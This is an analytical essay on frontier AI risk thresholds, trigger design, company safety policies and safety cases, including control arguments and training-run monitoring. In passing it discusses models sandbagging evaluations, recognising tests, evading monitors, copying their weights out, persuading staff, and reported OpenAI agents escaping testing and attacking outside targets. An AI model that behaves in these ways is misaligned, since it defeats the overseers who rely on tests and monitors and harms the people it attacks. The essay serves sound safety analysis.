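Capability tests measure what matters more directly, but a model can get a low score by deliberately underperforming. Risk estimates can account for safeguards and for who has access, but they are the least reliable of the four. Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but they come last, so an incident threshold can help prevent a loss of control only if smaller failures happen first and somebody notices them. Developers can also use more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both an incident and a model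 close to a capability threshold as reasons to strengthen safeguards.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

A risk threshold might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause $1 billion of damage must not rise by more than one percentage point. This is a principled starting point because it specifies the harm people want to avoid and how much risk of it they will accept. But nobody can reliably check a new model against it in the weeks before a release. Analysts can estimate in advance how capable a model would have to be to raise the chance by that much, so that the company's testers only have to find out whether the new model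 is that capable. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds could be used to make decisions more directly if the estimates improve, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set them.

One objection is that a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is no better than the estimate, though it may look better because a test score seems objective. The link between capability and risk also changes. The same model becomes less dangerous if hospitals improve their defences and more dangerous if criminals get better tools to use with it, so companies would have to derive their thresholds again regularly. For loss of control, most of the inputs are guesses, and it is doubtful that anyone can derive a threshold at all.

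These are good reasons to distrust the exact position of a capability threshold, but weaker reasons to skip the risk threshold, because a company that sets only a capability threshold has still accepted some level of risk without stating it.

### Calculating the added harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out this derivation for several companies at once. They wanted a minimum that every company could accept and outsiders could check. For deliberate misuse, they build on the method of Murray and colleagues and calculate the harm that a model adds in a year:

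Added harm = s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks values without it. The factor s depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers and lower when access is restricted. It can be above 1 when the weights are open, meaning that anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. If there are several kinds of attack, analysts add up the results.

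Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the model criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million. Losses total $500 million a year. With the model available to everyone, they make 12,000 attempts and 10 per cent succeed, so losses rise to $1.2 billion. The model therefore adds $700 million a year in losses.

Suppose also that a regulator will accept at most $400 million of added harm. With public access, the total can then rise to $900 million, which 12,000 attempts would cause at a success rate of 7.5 per cent. That success rate is the capability threshold, and the testers' job is to find the score that corresponds to it. The same calculation gives a different threshold for each kind of release:

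| Release | s | Added harm per year | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $1.4 billion | 5.8% |
| Public access | 1 | $700 million | 7.5% |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 | $70 million | 37.5% |
| Inside the company only | 0.01 | $7 million | No limit |

A single capability threshold for all releases would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The method counts only the harm that people do with the model, so internal use looks almost harmless in the last row, even though loss of control could begin there.

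### Cyberattacks: a usable trigger

Anterola and colleagues found cyber risk the most tractable because attacks are common and researchers can measure how well models carry them out. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that sum among ten kinds of attack and judge how much the cost of each would grow if everyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. They estimate the added harm at $67.9 billion a year.

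The threshold used for comparison is $1 billion, the amount in SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the level under public access. Only internal use clearly does this. Restricting the model to vetted customers might, but only if audits showed that the vetting, monitoring and security worked well enough.

The comparison is loose, because SB 53 refers to a single incident and the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. About 73 per cent of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing, and few such incidents would come close to $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, so the result for public access would hold even without those crimes. That result depends on the researchers' own judgement of how much the model would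 help skilled attackers.

The proposed trigger is much simpler than the calculation. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If a model completes the whole attack even some of the time, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), its developer must strengthen safeguards. None of the models from before 2026 managed this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

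OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having reached its policy's High threshold for cyber capability, which triggered extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions were at the company's discretion. A shared trigger would have led to the same response for both models.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this trigger would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. The trigger is therefore a sensible alarm, but it doesn't show that anyone can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold in practice. It marks the point where models began to succeed, which may be above or below the point where the harm becomes unacceptable.

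The trigger also needs more than ten attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten. Anterola and colleagues list models with no successes in ten attempts as having a success rate below 5 per cent, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the rate could be as high as 26 per cent. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they would act only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that condition. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can do something, but it means that developers who run fewer attempts are less likely to trigger action. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, and that number should be large.

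### Biological weapons: too little evidence

The same formula applies to biological attacks, but none of its three quantities has a usable record. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

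An attacker would have to complete several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If one stage succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, the whole attack cannot succeed more often than that, however much a model helps with the planning. So far, models have helped most with information, while the main obstacles are getting physical materials and practical skill. But attackers can sometimes choose among several routes, and if two independent routes each work 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. Laboratory automation may also remove some of the practical obstacles.

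The available tests measure different parts of this chain. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process, in which experts work with or without a model. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials had few participants, so these differences could be noise, and a model that recognised the trial might have deliberately underperformed.

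Anterola and colleagues describe what a trigger would look like but don't propose one to use now. It would require evidence that a model substantially raises the chance of success at the difficult stages, and nobody has collected that evidence yet. Companies have had to make decisions about biological risk without it, and they have done so by assuming the worst. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold for biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4.

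### AI research: measuring the speed of progress

AI that automates AI research could shorten the time available to prepare for every other danger, including loss of control. Because such AI doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, Anterola and colleagues gave up on calculating its harm and looked for a rate of progress that the companies already treat as alarming in their policies.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal rate, which they take to mean over a year. One of OpenAI's is a fivefold increase for several months, which they take to mean three. Measured as progress beyond the normal trend, the two are equal:

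(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

They chose the fivefold version as the shared minimum. To apply it, they use an index that combines many benchmarks, and compare a company's newest model with one released at least three months earlier. If C is the score, t the release date in years and r₀ the normal yearly gain, the model crosses the threshold when

(C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old) ≥ 5r₀

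Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the normal rate of 16.4 taken from two earlier Claude models. This increase did not cross the threshold. It did exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the increase.

The test is simple, and outsiders can do it with published scores. But by the time it triggers, 15 months' worth of progress has already happened in three months. It would also miss a slower acceleration that lasted longer. Progress at four times the normal rate would never cross the threshold, yet in a year it would produce 36 months of extra progress, three times as much as either company's wording allows. A limit on total extra progress would catch this slower acceleration.

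### What the companies' policies say

The policies of the three leading companies describe similar dangers in different terms. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this without people against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No threshold |
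| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
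| AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates | Doubles the rate of progress, plausibly through automation |

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, since it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't define how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's wording refers to what the model can do, which is easier to test. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI measures help with biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures help with cyberattacks against a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines prevent the gradual drift that can occur when each model only has to be about as safe as the last.

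A threshold also needs a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. Reaching High, by contrast, triggered security controls and, for biology and cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse. The missing plan for Critical mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model.

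Anthropic changed its approach most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set required safeguards for each capability level, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

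Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for external review. It also removed cyberattacks from the list of thresholds. The previous version had named them as a possible danger but had not set a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the same main parts.

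The newer policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Instead, a developer must argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe has not risen significantly. This lets Anthropic use all its evidence, which helps when the tests are poor, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

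Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons describes models that give significant help. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" met this description if it was read literally. It judged that the literal reading missed the danger it had in mind, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the text. Anthropic was open about the problem with the wording and may well be right about the danger, but a threshold offers little protection if the company can reinterpret it once it has a model to assess.

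OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a justified risk limit and a safety margin. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and divides most of them into three tiers. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and weapons closely follow High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but the tiers describe abilities and give no probability of harm.

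For loss of control, Tier 2 includes a model that can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. A developer could hardly use behavioural tests to tell that a model had reached Tier 3, so the important response has to come at Tier 2 or earlier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

### How far below the danger point

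A trigger needs a safety margin that covers the time it takes to build safeguards, as well as weak tests and later gains in ability. If D is the point where a model becomes dangerous, the trigger T should be no higher than

T = D − e − g × t

Here e is the largest amount by which the test might understate the model's ability, g is how much models improve per month, and t is the number of months until the next test plus the number needed to put the safeguards in place.

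The 32-step cyberattack shows roughly how far below the danger point a trigger might need to be. Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average in November 2025, Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview completed 22 in April. Suppose 22 steps is the danger point, the test may be off by two steps, developers test every two months, and safeguards take another month. Scores rose by about three steps a month between February and April, so the trigger should be at 22 − 2 − 3 × 3 = 11 steps. Opus 4.5 reached that score more than four months before Mythos Preview reached 22.

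A developer in February would have known only the earlier rate of about two steps a month, and so would have set the trigger at 14. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model in the series to pass it, only two months before Mythos Preview, but the plan required three months. If progress is accelerating, a margin based on past growth is too small. Models also improve in jumps, so it is safest to test during training as well as before release.

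Test error could be much larger than two steps. Anterola and colleagues report that giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has done so. This creates a safety margin without a formula for its size. Worse tests lead to an earlier response, so a company that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to improve its tests. The weakness is that the company itself judges what it has ruled out, using what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

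A trigger set far below the danger point will restrict some harmless models, and staff who see repeated false alarms may stop taking them seriously. It makes sense to use a low trigger for minor responses, such as more testing, and to keep disruptive ones, such as halting training, for a higher trigger that still leaves time to act.

### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of expert opinion. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 379 people to rate their agreement with 98 statements. 166 people took part, though many skipped some questions. Most of those invited belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside that network.

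Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different types of thresholds for different purposes, such as prompting closer scrutiny of a model or determining whether a company could release it. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should tell the public when a model crosses one. They did not agree on what else a company should do when that happens.

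They disagreed about using compute as a threshold. Some valued it because outsiders can check it, while others thought companies could easily game it and any limit would soon be out of date. But they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They were also unsure how many levels there should be and how to justify any particular number.

The agreement is probably weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Some participants doubted the idea anyway, because the methods for measuring risk and ability are so poor. The answers also predate most cases of a leading model crossing a threshold, so they are better evidence of what experts want from thresholds than of how well thresholds work.

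### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want all the leading companies to accept the same rules, so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

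They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what AI can do comes from training models to predict a very large body of text. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over n tokens is

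exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute, because it falls when training becomes more efficient as well as when developers use more computing power. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's published scores, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period, which came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

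Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one company's software divides it into 100 tokens and the other's into 50. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is 100. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

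Even a perfectly measured perplexity score would not show when a model becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score also doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Developers would need separate evidence to connect the score with that lead, much as they need a risk model to connect a capability test with harm.

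The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a limit that hasn't been specified. Altman and Brockman do suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers could turn that into a test, for example by measuring how many planted acts of sabotage the monitors catch. Someone other than the developer would have to run the test and decide what share is enough, because a developer that wants to go past the limit has an interest in the result.

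## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A limit on what a model can do has little effect unless someone decides what a developer must show before exceeding it. The burden of proof determines who must produce that evidence and what happens if it is weak. Several dangerous industries place the burden on the company, which must write a structured argument that its system is safe, called a safety case. AI companies have begun to copy this practice.

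### Two default decisions

In the United States, a company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but the government must show that a food supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale. AI developers could likewise hold a model back unless someone shows that it is safe, or release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The main risk of holding by default is withholding a harmless model, while the main risk of releasing by default is releasing a dangerous one.

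The same test result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose a company will accept a serious failure in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, and it sees none in 1,000 test conversations. Under release by default, the company would release the model, because nothing suggests that the failure rate is above the limit. But by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The test hasn't shown that the rate is within the limit, so under hold by default the company would not release the model.

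We can also calculate how often each approach leads to the wrong decision. At 95 per cent confidence, it takes at least four failures in 1,000 conversations to show that the failure rate is above the limit of one in 1,000. A model that averages three failures in 1,000, three times the limit, has a 65 per cent chance of failing fewer than four times and being released. To show that the rate is below the limit, the company needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. A model that averages one failure in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in that test and being held back.

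Release by default also gives companies less reason to test than hold by default does. A company that runs no tests has no evidence of either danger or safety, so release by default lets it go ahead, while hold by default makes it wait.

How strong the evidence should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, G the loss from withholding a safe one, and q the probability that the model is safe. Release has the higher expected value only if

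q > L / (L + G)

If the two losses, L and G, are equal, the model only needs to be more likely safe than not. If L is 99 times G, the company should be more than 99 per cent sure that the model is safe, and if L is a million times G, more than 99.9999 per cent sure. For a model that could cause extinction, the required confidence may be so high that no developer can reach it. Holding by default then amounts to a ban until the science improves, which is why the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are controversial.

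### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument, and the context in which it holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

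Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that this did not make companies think hard enough about how their own plants could fail. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In the nuclear, offshore and rail industries, a regulator must now approve a safety case before a company can build or operate certain facilities.

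Fixed rules are easier to check, but the regulator has to know in advance what makes a system safe. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and developers know the most about it. They acknowledge that reviewers would have to rely on judgement, which allows mistakes and favouritism. There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them think they do.

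In one of the worst safety case failures, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* concludes that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

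The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe produced a great deal of paperwork to confirm it, which safety engineers call "paper safety". AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors caused no disasters, and they have far less than 30 years of experience to justify their confidence.

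### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for programming. One danger is that the model might copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer that the company doesn't control. With invented figures, a safety case against this could begin as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not copy its weights out of the company in the next six months |
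| Context | Only staff use the model, on the company's own servers. The company must write a new case before retraining the model or giving customers access |
| Argument | The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. All outgoing data passes through one gateway, which lets through 5 gigabytes a day, so copying the weights would take 400 days |
| Evidence | A search for other routes out of the network, records from the gateway, and failed attempts by a team of testers to exceed the limit |

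A reviewer can now look for mistakes. If the model could compress its weights to a quarter of their size, it would need only 100 days, and the argument would fail. The company could fix this by cutting the daily limit to 2 gigabytes, which would raise the time to 250 days. The reviewer might also ask whether the model could persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a disk. The network evidence doesn't cover that, so the company would need another argument.

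A safety case needs an explanation of why the test results are good enough, as well as the results themselves. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that links a claim directly to its evidence without one. They also object that AI researchers tend to start the safety case only once a model is finished. Engineers make aircraft safe through decisions throughout the design, as well as through testing. An AI developer could likewise start before training, for instance by deciding what to leave out of the training data.

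### Weak, restrained or trustworthy

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is a baby, is in jail, or doesn't steal.

An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions. To support it, developers test the model on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the harmful ones. They also train it on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary testing missed. If it still fails by a wide margin, it probably can't do the harmful tasks either. This is the easiest argument to support with evidence, but the first to stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would have some dangerous abilities. Developers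 of the leading models mostly can't make this argument about cyberattacks anymore, because those models can sometimes complete a simulated attack on a whole company network.

A control argument relies on safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on outgoing data. Developers assume that the model will try its best to cause harm, and ask a team of testers to find ways around the safeguards. The testers' failure is good evidence of safety only if they are at least as skilled as the model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that it will become difficult to justify assuming they are once models can manipulate people as well as human experts can. Control arguments therefore last longer than inability arguments, but they also weaken as models become more capable.

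In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the model could cause the harm and could get past the safeguards, but claim that it won't. The argument doesn't depend on the model being weak, so in principle it could apply to a system of any ability. The evidence is hard to get, because developers must show that the model will behave well in situations they never tested, including very rare ones. They must also rule out that it is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm, which is hard if it can recognise a test. Clymer and colleagues think getting this evidence will probably take fundamental advances in research.

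"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" adds a fourth kind of argument, deference, in which people accept an AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe. But someone first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy, so the problem remains. The paper assesses 16 specific arguments, and none gets full marks on all three criteria of practicality, strength and suitability for very capable systems. As models improve, developers have to rely more on arguments they don't know how to test.

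### Safety cases at OpenAI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026 on targets nobody had asked them to attack. On 28 September that year, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's first guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any such run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

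The most detailed account of the guidelines comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that the documents should cover three things:

- **Training:** staff and AI agents look for flaws in the training tasks that would let a model score well by cheating, and track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** several layers of security surround the model, testers keep trying to break them, and nobody can alter the records of what the model did.
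- **Monitoring:** automated systems look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The senior leaders who review the case include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the claims. A new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

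Automatic pauses and individual vetoes put part of the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If nobody answers an alert, training now stops rather than continuing by default. But every reviewer with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move to the next stage. The safety argument changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Training runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff use a model, OpenAI also tests how well it follows their intentions, because the model will have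 more freedom to act. Before release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers. Separate reviews make sense because a model that is safe enough for one stage may be unsafe for the next.

The value of safety cases depends on whether reviewers can reject them. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told the employees testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

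The author of a dissent report also has to feel free to dissent. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they feared their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, dissent reports will be less honest than the guidelines require.

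### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to acceptable levels, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. Its 2026 policy relies on risk reports, and the company published a redacted version of one from August. Both kinds of document put the developer's reasoning in writing, but a safety case supports a decision to go ahead, while a risk report can describe a worrying level of risk without settling what to do about it. Since Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, such a report would not automatically stop its work.

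Publishing a safety case lets outside experts look for mistakes, but they can't check evidence that the company has removed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a partial solution in which outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for other companies. It also has a written policy that forbids retaliation against staff who report breaches of its safety policy. These measures should make it harder to hide a weak argument, though the evaluators would still need the power to report what they find.

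### Mathematical guarantees

The most demanding kind of safety case includes a mathematical proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, they note, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
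- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir, and the safety specification is that the water must never rise above 95 metres. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 5 metres a day, and opening the gates fully lowers it by 6 metres a day. The level starts below 90 metres, and a simple program outside the AI system opens the gates fully whenever the level is 90 metres or more at the start of the day.

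If the water is below 90 metres at the start of a day, it can rise by at most 5 metres that day, so it stays below 95. If it starts between 90 and 95, the open gates release more water than flows in, and the level falls by at least 1 metre. The water therefore never rises above 95 metres, whatever the AI system does on days that start below 90. No number of tests could show this, because tests can cover only some of the possible sequences of weather and decisions.

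Such proofs used to be very slow to write for real software. By late 2026, AI systems could write long proofs in days or weeks that would have taken people years. People don't have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a much simpler program can check every step. This makes it far more realistic to verify software that surrounds a model, such as the gateway in the earlier example.

But the reservoir could still overflow if a storm raised the level by 8 metres in a day or a gate jammed. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would rely on a world model that was wrong. Opening the gates might also drown people downstream, which the specification doesn't mention. Faster proofs solve neither problem, and both are much harder for a general-purpose model. Its world model might have to include how people react to its advice, and its specification would need a definition of harm.

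Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are difficult to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once and making the world model deliberately pessimistic. That could work well for a power grid or a factory, where engineers can list most of what matters. Probably no one could do the same for a system that talks to millions of people, so for now proofs are most useful as evidence for particular steps in a wider safety case.

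### Could approval become a formality?

Some people who want AI development to slow down oppose relying on safety cases. One of them is Alek Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan that Westover criticises in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* would require a company to stop development if auditors found its case for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover thinks the plan would stop companies too late, and also objects to the safety cases themselves because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", and warns that auditors with no clear standard could favour some companies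 over others.

The numbers support the first part of this objection. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument for meeting this limit is wrong, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of such an event if it is wrong. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* then gives a total yearly risk of about one in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. For the risk to meet the limit, reviewers would have to be about 99.999 per cent sure of the argument. No current argument about a dangerously capable model deserves that much confidence.

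Writing a safety case might even make people's judgement worse. Feakins and colleagues report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, much as the people behind the Nimrod safety case did.

The best reply is that outsiders can challenge a judgement only if the reasoning behind it is written down. In the example about copying weights, the reviewer found the mistake because the company had stated the size of the file and the daily limit. If an executive had just declared the network secure, the reviewer would have had nothing to check. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument shows which conclusions to revise when the evidence changes, for instance when a safeguard stops working.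 Westover would ideally have a competent team make an overall judgement about how fast AI should progress, but admits that people could not agree on this or write it into law. Such a team would also face pressure to approve, and its reasons would be harder to examine.

Buhl and colleagues also accept that nobody yet knows how to show that very capable models are safe, and they conclude that developers should not deploy such models until somebody does. Reviewers who follow that rule will refuse to approve a model without a convincing safety argument. Westover therefore disagrees with them about whether reviewers would actually refuse when billions of dollars depend on the decision. The warnings that OpenAI's executives ignored suggest that Westover's doubt is reasonable, at least when the reviewers work for the developer.

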